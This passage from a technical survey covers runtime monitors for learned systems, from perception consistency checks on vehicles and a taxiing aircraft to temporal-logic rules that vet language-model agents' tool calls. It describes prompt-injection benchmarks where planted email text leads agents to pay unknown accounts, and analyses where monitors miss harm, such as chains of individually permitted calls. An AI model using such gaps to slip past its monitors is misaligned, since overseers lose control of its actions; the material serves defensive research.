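| Street video and driving data | Three vehicles do not overlap heavily | 100% |
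| Driving data | Camera and lidar detections agree | 98% |
| Heart recordings | The diagnosis does not switch back and forth within 30 seconds | 100% |

Some of the errors in the street video involved boxes with confidence scores in the top 10%. A monitor that reacts only to low confidence would have missed them.

The flagged examples also helped improve the models. When a car's box disappears for one frame, a program can fill it in from the frames before and after and use the result as a training label. Retraining on these labels raised the street-video detector's score on a standard accuracy measure from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100, without new human labels. The gain for heart recordings was much smaller, from 70.7 to 72.1 per cent accuracy.

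These numbers date from 2020 and come from a detector trained on still images, which is a likely reason it was unstable on video. A more lasting limitation is that the table gives the share of alarms that were justified but not the share of all errors that caused an alarm, and a safety engineer needs both. Even the perfect scores are less precise than they look, since 50 correct alarms out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 94 per cent. Kang and colleagues also say they had not thoroughly tested the method in systems that must react quickly.

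The rules also depend on the frame rate. The driving data had only two frames per second, which was too few to check whether vehicles flicker.

Model assertions can apply to outputs other than images. One example in the paper is a rule that generated text should not contain the same word twice in a row, a much simpler precursor of the rules for agents' actions in the next section.

### Rules about the conditions of use

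The rules so far detect errors that have already appeared in the output. A monitor can also check whether the system is in conditions where errors are likely. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which it is designed or approved. For a self-driving car, these include road types, speed range and environmental conditions (*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, 2023). The car should detect when it leaves this domain and bring itself to a safe state.

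The designer of a radio link can specify how much interference it should tolerate. The same paper notes that the domain of a system with learned parts may be hard to define in advance. Nobody chose the angle of sunlight at which TaxiNet stops being reliable, so the engineers have to find it.

*Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* (Torfah, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning the domain. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, cites it together with a companion paper on black-box models. The exact density of fog is available in a simulator but not on an aircraft, so for the domain to be monitorable, the learned condition has to use something the aircraft can measure, such as the contrast of the camera image.

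Engineers can learn such a condition without looking inside the network. They simulate the system under many different conditions, record whether each run met the requirement, and fit a simple rule that predicts the result from the measurable quantities. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 simulated runs fail, and that image contrast was below some threshold in 200 runs, including 80 of the failures. If the system operates only above the threshold, its failure rate falls from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent (20 of the remaining 800 runs), but it also refuses 120 runs that would have gone well. Raising the threshold would prevent more failures but also rule out more good runs.

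A later paper by Torfah and others covers learning ensembles of such monitors (in Katsaros and Nenzi, *Runtime Verification*, 2023). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) also derives operational conditions from data.

### From simulation to an on-board monitor

Researchers at NASA have built a monitor with both kinds of rule for a system very similar to TaxiNet. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) introduced the approach, and *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a larger version with 28 rules.

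Their statistical tool, SYSAI, chooses a starting position and other conditions, runs the whole system in a flight simulator and records how far the aircraft strays from the line. Each run takes about 3 minutes, so the tool can't try every combination. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and can then concentrate new runs near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. One result is a region of starting positions and headings from which the aircraft should stay within 40 feet (about 12 metres) of the line. The on-board monitor, R2U2, stores a simplified version of this region, such as an ellipse.

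R2U2 reads signals from the aircraft once per second and checks them against temporal-logic rules. Among them are:

- An aircraft near the right-hand edge of the runway must not point further right for more than 10 seconds.
- The network's estimates must neither stay frozen for long nor jump around.
- When taxiing begins, the network's estimate must be close to the position given by the navigation system.
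- The system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30 local time.

The restriction to certain hours came from the simulations. The network was trained only on images from 9 in the morning. It was less reliable on earlier images because they were darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that caused errors. The rule is easy to check and dispute. An airport engineer could point out that the shadow at 14:30 differs between June and December, and between runways that face different directions, so the time of day is a rough substitute for the position of the sun.

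The monitor, R2U2, can also switch between the aircraft's two neural networks. With dirt on the camera lens, the first network performed better overall but failed when the dirt covered certain parts of the image, while the second was less accurate but less sensitive to the dirt's position. R2U2 switches to the second network when dirt appears in a critical place. If neither network meets the requirements, a conventional system with restricted abilities takes over. Another rule limits how often the monitor may switch.

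He and Schumann ignore short breaches to avoid too many false alarms. They don't report how many false alarms remain or how many dangerous situations the monitor catches. Their work is therefore good evidence that engineers can obtain rules and thresholds from simulation, but it doesn't show how well the rules protect an aircraft.

### Consistent and wrong

On the most dangerous path in the TaxiNet analysis, the network makes the same mistake twice in a row, and the controller wrongly turns right both times. If this happens mid-run, none of the four rules above catches it. The two estimates agree, so there is no jump, and two seconds is too short for them to count as frozen. The rule about the right-hand edge doesn't apply because the estimated position is on the line and the heading is to the left.

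Missed objects are an even clearer case, because a rule that begins "for every object in this frame" covers only the objects on the detector's list, and a pedestrian missed in every frame is never on it. A detector that always returned an empty list would satisfy every rule of this form. Hekmatnejad and colleagues state the assumption behind most of their rules: "Object detector always detects objects." Similarly, a cyclist whom the system labels a pedestrian throughout would satisfy a rule that an object's class must stay the same.

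Consistency rules can therefore find intermittent errors but not persistent ones. Imagine two detectors that get the same score in a frame-by-frame test because each misses 10 per cent of pedestrian sightings. The first occasionally misses every pedestrian, while the second always detects nine out of ten pedestrians and never detects the tenth. The rule about vanishing objects would flag many of the first detector's misses and none of the second's, although a vehicle using the second is far more likely to hit somebody.

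For the same reason, the high percentages in the model-assertion table show only that an alarm is strong evidence of a model error. A long period without alarms is much weaker evidence that the model is right, and how weak depends on how many of its errors persist.

### Comparing independent sensors

The usual reply is to compare outputs from different instruments. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so it doesn't depend on daylight. If the camera's detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing throughout the crossing, the lidar's detector may still find the person. Every frame would then violate a rule that the two detectors' lists must match.

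Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a function of a few lines that loops through the lidar's boxes and counts those that overlap no camera box. An engineer would need a second loop to find objects that the camera detects and the lidar misses. In their test on driving data, a rule of this kind was right in 98 per cent of the examples it flagged.

Comparing sensors can also expose an error sooner than a rule about time. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe a scene from nuScenes, the same driving dataset, in which an approaching car is visible in the camera image but has no lidar points on it, so it is missing from the lidar's labels until the next frame. Their rule that an approaching car must already have existed in the previous frame exposes the error only once the car appears in the labels. At two frames per second, a car approaching at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the observer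 comes about 14 metres closer between frames. Comparing the camera with the lidar could have exposed the error at once if the camera's detector had recognised the car.

The value of comparing camera and lidar detections depends on how often both detectors miss the same pedestrian. Suppose the camera's detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians and the lidar's misses 4 per cent. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss 0.2 per cent of pedestrians. If the camera's detector also misses every pedestrian the lidar's misses, the figure is 4 per cent. Shared misses can have a common cause, such as heavy rain that affects both sensors or a parked van that blocks both views. Because a shared miss triggers no alarm, engineers can't use the alarms to estimate how often it happens, and they need separate information about who was on the road.

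Two networks that use the same camera are even less independent. Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal by Mallick and others to use TQTL to compare two pedestrian detectors in extreme weather. This can show which detector performs better in fog, but if the fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, both will probably miss the person.

Disagreement between sensors also doesn't show which one is right. If a car brakes at every mismatch, it will sometimes brake hard unnecessarily in fast traffic, but if it waits for the sensors to agree, it may wait too long. Comparing more sources can help. The PerSyS system checks many outputs of a perception system against each other and gives formal guarantees about the number of inconsistencies. Hekmatnejad and colleagues object that PerSyS relies heavily on a correct model of how the outputs should relate.

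Some properties have no independent second source to check them against. Lidar can confirm that a traffic light is there but not that it is red. For the taxiing aircraft, the navigation system could in principle check the network throughout the run, but He and Schumann's rule compares the network's position estimate with the navigation system's only at the start. They include satellite positioning to improve the monitor but don't treat its measurements as verified. If satellite positioning were always accurate enough to correct the camera, the aircraft could steer by it and would hardly need the camera.

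## Written rules for the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling software tools. To pay a bill, for example, the model outputs the name of a payment tool, a payee and an amount, and the surrounding program passes this call to the bank. A monitor placed between the model and its tools can read each call in full before the call takes effect.

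Rules for an agent's calls avoid one problem of the perception rules in the previous section. A bounding box only estimates where a pedestrian is and may be wrong, whereas the call "pay €180 to Weber" causes the payment. The monitor can also delay a call while it checks the rules, which is rarely possible with a moving car.

But the text in the log still needs interpretation. The log contains every word of an email the agent sends, but not whether the email reveals a patient's diagnosis. Users also state their wishes in text, and "yes, go ahead" may refer to a payment, a draft letter or both.

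### A payment rule on six events

Suppose a household's agent must follow the rule "no payment unless the user has confirmed this amount to this payee". As a formula, this is

always, for every payee p and amount a: pay(p, a) ⇒ once confirmed(p, a)

The formula "once B" uses the temporal operator "once" and is true if B was true at some earlier moment. Past-time formulas like this suit a monitor that must allow or block each call, because when the call arrives, the log already contains everything needed to evaluate them.

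For this rule, the monitor needs to store only the confirmed pairs of payee and amount, not the whole log. In the invented log below, the user confirms payments on a form that records the payee and the amount.

| Event | Log entry | Stored pairs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent calls pay(Weber, €180) | none | block |
| 2 | User confirms €180 to Weber | (Weber, €180) | no call to decide |
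| 3 | Agent calls pay(Weber, €180) | (Weber, €180) | allow |
| 4 | Agent calls pay(Weber, €210) | (Weber, €180) | block |
| 5 | Agent calls pay(Weiss, €180) | (Weber, €180) | block |
| 6 | Agent calls pay(Weber, €180) | (Weber, €180) | allow |

The monitor blocks event 1 because the user hasn't confirmed anything yet, event 4 because of the amount, and event 5 because of the payee. A simpler monitor that recorded only that the user had confirmed some payment would have allowed events 4 and 5.

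At event 6 the agent pays Weber a second time. The formula permits this, since the user did once confirm €180 to Weber, but the user almost certainly didn't want it. The author of the rule can require a confirmation that no payment has used up:

always, for every p and a: pay(p, a) ⇒ before this call, (no pay(p, a)) since confirmed(p, a)

"A since B" requires B at some earlier moment and A at every moment after it. The monitor implements the new rule by deleting a pair as soon as it allows the payment, so it blocks event 6 until the user confirms again.

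### Exact and judged predicates

A program can check from the call alone whether the agent is paying €180 to Weber. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system built entirely from such exact predicates. Its predicates include whether the agent has called a certain tool, whether an argument such as a file path matches a pattern, whether the caller holds a permission and how often the agent has already used a tool. ContrAgent turns each rule into a state machine, which always gives the same verdict on the same log, and blocks the first call that would irreversibly break the rule.

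A precisely defined predicate can still fail to identify which person a name refers to. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses the request "Can you help me transfer $100 to Bob?" Bob is the user's son, but the user may also have a new colleague called Bob. The paper's rule has a trigger (a transfer), a check (the recipient is not a verified family member) and an enforcement (ask the user). The check can distinguish the two Bobs only if somebody maintains a list of family members that identifies them by more than a first name.

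Other predicates, such as "this message discloses health data", need the judgement of a person, a trained classifier or another language model. A search for the word "diabetes" would miss "her insulin has arrived" and would wrongly flag a nutrition newsletter that mentions diabetes.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, use a language model. An expert defines each predicate in a sentence, such as "a person x consumes or attempts to consume chewing gum or bubble gum", and combines the predicates into rules:

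InRailway(x) ⇒ not ChewGum(x)

The model reads a text and labels a predicate "true", "false" or "unknown" for each person in it. Ordinary logic then determines from these labels who has provably broken the rule. In one scene, Alex chews gum on a Singapore train and the gum lands on a stranger's shirt. The predicate ChewGum is true for Alex and unknown for the stranger, so only Alex has provably broken the rule.

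RvLLM checks a model's answers rather than its tool calls, but its results are useful evidence about how well predicates judged by a model work. Zhang and colleagues asked 13 models to find violations of Singapore's railway regulations in 304 scenes. GPT-4.1 found 57.7 per cent of the violations on its own and 81.1 per cent with RvLLM, while its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 8.7 per cent. Some rise in both figures was likely, because the combined system reports a violation whenever either part does. Only 24 scenes were harmless, so one extra false alarm changes the rate by about four percentage points. The same model also both looked for violations and judged the predicates, so a misreading of the scene could affect both tasks.

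Judgement also takes time. RvLLM needed between 1.6 and 15.8 seconds per scene, depending on the model. AgentSpec's predicates are short Python functions, and evaluating them took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task. When AgentSpec refers a doubtful action to the user or to a language model, the delay depends on how fast they answer.

### Where the rules come from

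Wang and colleagues wrote their main set of rules by hand, and in the RvLLM study a research scientist spent three days encoding 31 of the 53 railway regulations. Companies' policy documents are far longer, and two other systems use language models to turn policies into rules.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract rules from documents such as the EU AI Act and a company handbook and translate them into temporal logic. GPT-4o also rewrites vague rules and merges duplicates, and experts may then correct the result. At run time, models and other tools determine whether the predicates are true, and a program checks the formulas.

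Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) at Google developed *VeriGuard*, which starts from a request in plain language. A language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, and the constraints the function must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function and then uses a program verifier to prove that it meets the constraints.

| System | Author of the rules | Test | Violations caught | Effect on harmless cases |
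|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Researchers | Hazardous and safe tasks for a household robot | All | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| RvLLM | A research scientist | Scenes on Singapore's railways | 30.0–94.0%, depending on the model | 0–17.4% false alarms |
| ShieldAgent | GPT-4o | Recordings of web agents | 90.1% of broken rules identified | 4.8% false alarms |
| VeriGuard | A language model (GPT-4o in this row) | Web actions forbidden to certain users | 99.0% | 8.7% of blocks were wrong |

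These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. AgentSpec got its perfect score with rules that the researchers wrote from descriptions of the risks in the test, so its results for an agent that writes and runs code are more informative. The published counts add up to 333 flagged programs out of the 422 that the agent tried to run in response to risky instructions. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, or about one in six. Most of the programs that AgentSpec didn't flag came from categories in which the agent had not produced the fault that the instructions asked for.

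ShieldAgent's accuracy on recordings didn't carry over fully to live use. When it gave an agent feedback at each step, the share of successful tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent on a software-development site and from 67.9 to 80.5 per cent on a map site. On the first site, the agent still broke the policy in about half of the tasks it completed. ShieldAgent also took 31 to 34 seconds per sample, which is too slow to check every small action.

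The outcome also depends on what happens after an alarm. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
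| Block the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

An agent that learns why its call failed can often find a permitted way to do the task. Asking the agent for a new plan without blocking the call is risky, because it may make the call anyway.

### When the rule misstates the policy

Even a monitor that applies its rules perfectly gives no protection if the rules are wrong, and language models do write wrong rules. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, to write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. For the household robot, 95.6 per cent of the actions the rules stopped were risky, but the rules stopped only 71.0 per cent of all risky actions. For the code agent, they stopped 87.3 per cent of risky actions.

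o1's rule against harmful pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rule about heating unsuitable objects did not cover a kettle full of wine. Its rule against deleting critical configuration files protected the files named in the examples but not similar ones. Its rule for driving in fog or rain applied the 30 km/h speed limit only to the fast lane. Newer models would probably avoid some of these errors, but all four rules look plausible on a quick read.

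ShieldAgent gives each rule a weight learned from examples, because some rules may be faulty. Breaking a rule then counts against an action but does not necessarily block it. This reduces false alarms, but an action that breaks a correct rule can also pass. Most users would prefer a rule against payments without consent to have no exceptions.

Human review is the most direct remedy. The hand-written driving rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios that Wang and colleagues tested, while o1's rules did so in five. This is better evidence for having people write the rules than for having them review o1's, because nobody measured how many of o1's mistakes a reviewer would have found. Expert review is optional in ShieldAgent, whose published accuracy doesn't separate the reviewers' contribution from GPT-4o's. VeriGuard's users answer specific questions, which is probably easier than reading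 code. If no user is available, the system selects the most plausible interpretation itself.

VeriGuard's proof shows that the code meets the constraints, but not that the constraints express the policy. Suppose the policy forbids emails to anyone outside the company, and the model writes a constraint that covers the main recipients but omits people in copy. A function with the same omission can still be proved to meet the constraint. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user must check the constraints for the proof to show that the code follows the policy.

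Errors can also occur at run time, because a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the values that the verified function receives. In one example from the researchers' instructions to the model, the agent is to email "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson". The expected answer includes the address dona@example.com, which isn't in the text. If Dona's real address were different, the function would correctly approve an address that the email wasn't going to. For tool calls, a designer can avoid this by copying the recipient directly from the call.

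The experiments give little evidence about the value of the proof. In a test of VeriGuard's components, the share of successful attacks fell from 53.5 to about 10 per cent with the first generated function, and to 0 with validation and testing. The proof came last, when the share was already 0 and could not fall further. Asking a language model directly whether each action broke the policy also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2 per cent of its tasks, compared with 63.3 per cent under VeriGuard. The proof may still matter for rare inputs that the benchmark doesn't contain.

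### Permitted steps and a forbidden outcome

Even a correct rule about individual calls can miss a harmful sequence of calls. Suppose an agent may refund up to €100 without approval. It could issue twelve refunds of €90 to the same customer, each within the limit, for a total of €1,080.

The rule can instead cover the whole run. A monitor can add each refund to a running total and block any call that would take the total above €100. ContrAgent supports such totals and counts within a session, but a monthly budget needs a total that carries over between sessions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, points out that plain past-time logic can't add up numbers, so rules about totals and rates need a more expressive language.

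A rule over the whole run can also require a later action, such as notifying the customer after every refund. ContrAgent can't block anything under such a rule, because the agent may still send the notice, so it can report a violation only when the session ends. For payments and deletions, it is therefore better to require the safeguard before the action. *VIGIL* (2026) also applies temporal rules to a whole run and makes each decision with one query to an automated logic solver.

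*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such rules. The researchers replayed recorded runs through an existing monitor without running an agent. Their five general rules require approval before risky kinds of action, such as deletions, payments and sending data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails or web pages tries to mislead the agent, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks but also 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2 per cent of the harmless runs. The researchers consider this good enough to select cases for human review but not to block actions.

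The false alarms occurred because the recordings contain no approvals. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky kind, as a simple list of tool names would have done.

A rule that used information from earlier in the run did better. In two banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transactions, and in the attacked run it goes to an account mentioned only in an email. The last call alone doesn't reveal the difference. Kekatos and colleagues therefore flagged only payments to payees who had never appeared in the account data:

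| Rule for payments | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every payment without an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Flag payments to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |

False alarms fell from 11 to 6, but on only 25 harmless runs. On 700 harmless banking runs recorded with many different models, the second rule removed 75 false alarms. It still can't recognise a legitimate first payment to a new supplier. The user's confirmation would be the natural evidence for such a payment.

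Rules over sequences also help only if their author anticipated the relevant actions. In STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from tool calls that look harmless individually, the five general rules flagged the final, harmful action in 71.8 per cent of cases. The other 136 attacks ended in actions the rules did not cover, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry. On a broader collection called R-Judge, the rules flagged only 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records. Most of the harm there lies in what the agent writes, such as private information or bad advice, and detecting it requires judged predicates.

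Kekatos and colleagues also propose tying each approval to the exact payee and amount, as the payment rule above does, but they could not test this. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start of each run and cannot answer a proposal. In STAC, the user gives permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 attacks. Approvals are common in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for agents, where 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recordings contain explicit permission before the agent changes any data. However, τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so tests on it could measure how often the payment rule blocks legitimate payments but not how many harmful ones it stops.

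## The case for reading meaning from learned representations

A monitor can check the payment rule in the previous section because the payee and the amount appear in the log as text. A camera image has no such entries. To check the rule "the robot does not drop the cup before it reaches the shelf", a monitor has to decide for each frame whether the gripper is holding the cup, and nobody can write down which pixel values mean "holding". Engineers usually train a detector for this one condition. A rule about spilling would need another detector, with its own training data and errors.

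Some researchers argue that trained networks already contain the missing definitions. A network that recognises traffic signs turns pixels into more useful quantities, and images with similar content tend to produce similar values in its later layers. A predicate could therefore be a condition on those values. The values can come from the component itself or from a separate network trained on a large collection of images. Either way, someone must still show that they mean what the specification's writer thinks they mean.

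### Patterns seen in training

A neuron with a ReLU activation is "on" if its output is positive and "off" if its output is 0. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons in a late layer were on for each training image that the network classified correctly. The patterns recorded for a class form its "comfort zone". In operation, a monitor warns if a new image's pattern lies outside the comfort zone of the class the network chose.

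With dozens of neurons, many harmless images produce a pattern slightly different from any recorded one. The researchers therefore add to the zone all patterns that differ from a recorded one in at most γ neurons. If 001 is the only recorded pattern and γ is 1, the zone also contains 101, 011 and 000. They tested this on a network that misreads 1.19 per cent of handwritten digits. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

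| γ | Images that cause a warning | Warnings that concern a misread digit | Misread digits that cause a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

A larger zone makes each warning more informative, but the monitor misses more errors. At γ = 2, it gives no warning for about five out of six misread digits.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka point out that a warning always means that the pattern is new, and they expect this certainty to help with safety certification. But a new pattern does not necessarily mean that the network has made a mistake. Even at γ = 2, about two thirds of the warnings were for digits that the network had classified correctly.

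On/off patterns leave out how strongly a neuron responds. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record the smallest and largest value of each neuron for each class. The ranges for a class form a box, and a new image passes if its values lie inside the box of the class the network chose. In their two-neuron example, the training inputs of one class, here called A, give the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The box for class B runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second.

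Suppose the network assigns five new inputs to class A. The on/off monitor in the table uses γ = 0.

| Neuron values | On/off monitor | Box monitor | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.47) | accept | accept | among the training values of A |
| (0.00, 0.46) | warn | warn | first neuron off |
| (0.02, 0.35) | accept | warn | inside the box of B |
| (0.20, 0.40) | accept | warn | between the boxes |
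| (0.31, 0.505) | accept | accept | in an empty corner of A's box |

Both neurons were on for every training input of class A, so the on/off monitor accepts any input that switches both on, including the third, whose values are typical of class B. The box monitor rejects the third input but accepts the last, although no training input of class A had similar values. Henzinger and colleagues reduce the empty space inside the box by clustering the training values and drawing a smaller box around each cluster.

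The range check on the Audi network described earlier is also a box. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) treats on/off patterns and ranges as two versions of one general method. Boxes are popular because they take little computation. Henzinger and colleagues checked several layers in less than a millisecond per image, while the on/off monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes instead of more complicated shapes, partly because they require less computation.

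To test the box monitor, the researchers trained networks on some classes in a data set and then showed them images from all the classes. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 has to label a picture of a 7 as one of those five digits, and it often does so with high confidence, so a monitor that used only confidence performed poorly.

Henzinger and colleagues also prove that if no further example of a known class would enlarge the boxes, any input that causes a warning does not belong to the class the network has chosen. They imitated this condition by building the boxes from the test images as well, which removed the false alarms. Engineers could never confirm that they had collected enough examples to meet the condition for a camera on a public road.

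These monitors detect novelty, which is useful, but a model can answer correctly when a pattern is new and still make mistakes when it is familiar. The monitors also do not check specific conditions in the world, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup.

### Rules mined from activations

Labelled examples can connect activation patterns to a chosen property. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that produces rules of the form

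for every x: σ(Fₗ(x)) ⇒ P(F(x))

Here F(x) is the network's output, Fₗ(x) the values of the neurons at layer l, and σ a condition on some of those values. The user chooses the output property P, for example "the label is 5" or "the label is correct". The tool then looks for a suitable σ:

1. It runs the network on a set of examples and records the neuron values.
2. It marks each example according to P.
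3. It trains a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about neuron values that separates the marked examples.
4. It turns each path through the tree that ends in examples of only one kind into a rule.
5. It tests the rules on other examples and can pass a rule to a verifier for proof.

One published rule uses 12 conditions on a layer of ten neurons to describe the digit 5. It covers 4,332 training images, and in the test set it covers 78 per cent of the fives and no other digits. The verifier took 15 seconds to prove the rule for the ranges of pixel and neuron values found in the images the rule covers.

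This proof shows less than it seems to, because the layer appears to contain the network's scores for the ten digits. The conditions require the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for eight other digits to be below 1,800, so none of those eight can outscore 5. The verifier only had to rule out 9. A rule for the digit 2 on the previous layer was harder to prove. The verifier ruled out six of the nine wrong labels and ran out of time on the other three.

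P can concern features that people understand instead of the network's label. Gopinath and colleagues have also used such features, so that a rule links neuron values to the words in a requirement. Someone then has to label the examples with those features.

To check outputs at run time, the tool learns rules for correct and incorrect answers and uses them to mark each new output as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The guard that more than halved the two-step risk in the TaxiNet analysis uses neuron rules of this kind.

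The method has had less success on a larger network, CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions to judge how well a picture and a text match. Gopinath and colleagues used CLIP to tell cars from trucks, and it classified 98 per cent of 5,173 images correctly. They then mined one of its inner layers for rules for its correct and incorrect answers. The rules they report made no mistakes on the training examples.

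On new images, the rules did little better than chance. The published percentages imply a test set with 100 correct and 49 incorrect answers. The rule for correct answers matched 103 images, and 69 of those answers were correct. That is 67 per cent, the same share as in the whole test set. The rule for incorrect answers matched 11 images, and only 4 of those answers were incorrect.

A likely reason is that the layer's neurons produce 263,168 values per image, while the tool had only 348 training examples. With so many values to choose from, a few will separate almost any two groups of examples by coincidence. These results don't yet support Gopinath and colleagues' view that the rules show potential for large models.

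### Attempts to reproduce the results

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared Prophecy with two published methods for predicting whether a network's answer is right. Two of the people behind Prophecy took part in the study.

SelfChecker determines which class the values at each of several layers most resemble. It raises an alarm if most of those layers indicate a different class from the final answer. DeepInfer works backwards from the output through the network's weights to derive conditions on the input. It treats an answer as unreliable if the input breaks too many of them.

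The researchers reproduced SelfChecker's results on the one image network supplied with it. This network misclassified 1,955 of 10,000 images. SelfChecker flagged 1,251 of the errors, along with 239 correct answers. Of the answers it let through, 8.3 per cent were still wrong, a large improvement on the 19.6 per cent without the check.

DeepInfer came with 29 small networks for tables of data, such as loan applications and medical measurements. The new results matched the published numbers for 8 networks but not for the other 21. Some of the new results were also poor. One network was wrong about 393 of 2,116 bank customers, and DeepInfer flagged none of them. Another was wrong about 2 of 200 credit applicants, and DeepInfer flagged 152 applicants.

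Part of the trouble was the software, which contained duplicate scripts and fixed values that its users would not expect. Another part was the definition of success. SelfChecker counted a misclassification as a "positive", whereas the word usually means a correct prediction, and DeepInfer's published figures seemed to mix the two definitions. Readers cannot interpret a "true positive rate" without knowing which definition applies.

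Pinconschi and colleagues then ran the tools on each other's data. They had to modify DeepInfer to process images, but it then generally performed best on both kinds of data. Only Prophecy handled both without changes. The ranking is more credible because it doesn't favour the tool that two of the researchers had built. The researchers conclude that the field needs much more work before such checks are sound enough for safety-critical use.

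### Activation patterns as specifications

Activation patterns can also stand in for the missing definition in an offline proof. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) starts from a weakness of pixel bounds. Real images of the same digit differ by far more than any bound a verifier can prove, so a proof about the neighbourhood of every training image would cover practically none of the images the network later receives.

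Their specification for a digit consists of two sets of neurons, one that must be on and one that must be off. All other neurons are free. A number δ controls which neurons are in the sets. With δ = 0.99, a neuron must be on if it was on for at least 99 per cent of the training images of that digit, and off if it was off for at least 99 per cent. Lowering δ adds neurons to the sets, so fewer images fit the pattern. The results for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images, show the effect:

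| δ | Images of a 1 that fit the pattern | Images of other digits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, a verifier proved that the network assigns the label 1 to every possible input that fits the pattern. The pattern covers 84 per cent of the test images of 1s, far more than pixel bounds do. At δ = 1, the verifier found counterexamples. For each of the other digits, between 71 and 82 per cent of the test images fitted that digit's pattern at δ = 0.99, as did a few images of different digits. The researchers also proved that no input can fit the patterns of two digits at once.

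Geng and colleagues call the pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but it defines only what this network treats as a 1. If the network has learned to classify certain sevens as ones, those sevens may fit the pattern, and the proof then guarantees that the network will mislabel them. The pattern comes from the same neurons that produce the answer, so it can share the network's errors. A specification network has errors too, but they can differ from those of the network under examination.

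The proof is still useful during operation. A monitor can check whether a new image fits the pattern. If it does, no small change that preserves the pattern can alter the label. However, the monitor can't determine whether the image shows a 1.

### Predicates over a pretrained encoder

Retraining a component changes its activations, so engineers have to rebuild every box and rule. The activations may also not represent the concept at all. The Audi network, for example, appeared to discard information about vehicles in adjacent lanes. A separate network, called an encoder, avoids both problems if it has learned from a wide enough range of images. It turns each image into an embedding.

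Kapoor and colleagues, whose definition of semantic correctness appeared earlier, build a whole specification language on embeddings. In Embedding Temporal Logic, the engineer describes a condition with reference images, for example a few pictures of an open gripper next to an object. The encoder turns these into a set of target embeddings, Z. For the current image with embedding z, the monitor computes

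δ(z) = min over all targets g in Z of d(z, g)

where d is a distance between vectors. The predicate is true if δ(z) ≤ ε, so the current image has to be close enough to at least one reference image. An engineer can replace the minimum by the maximum, which requires closeness to all of them, or reverse the comparison to require that the image stay away from the targets.

The rest is ordinary temporal logic. A predicate's satisfaction margin is ε − δ(z), and margins combine as they did for the taxiing aircraft.

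In the published example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the specification requires that this condition always hold. The threshold is 0.409.

| Frame | Distance to nearest target | Margin of the predicate | Margin of "always" so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
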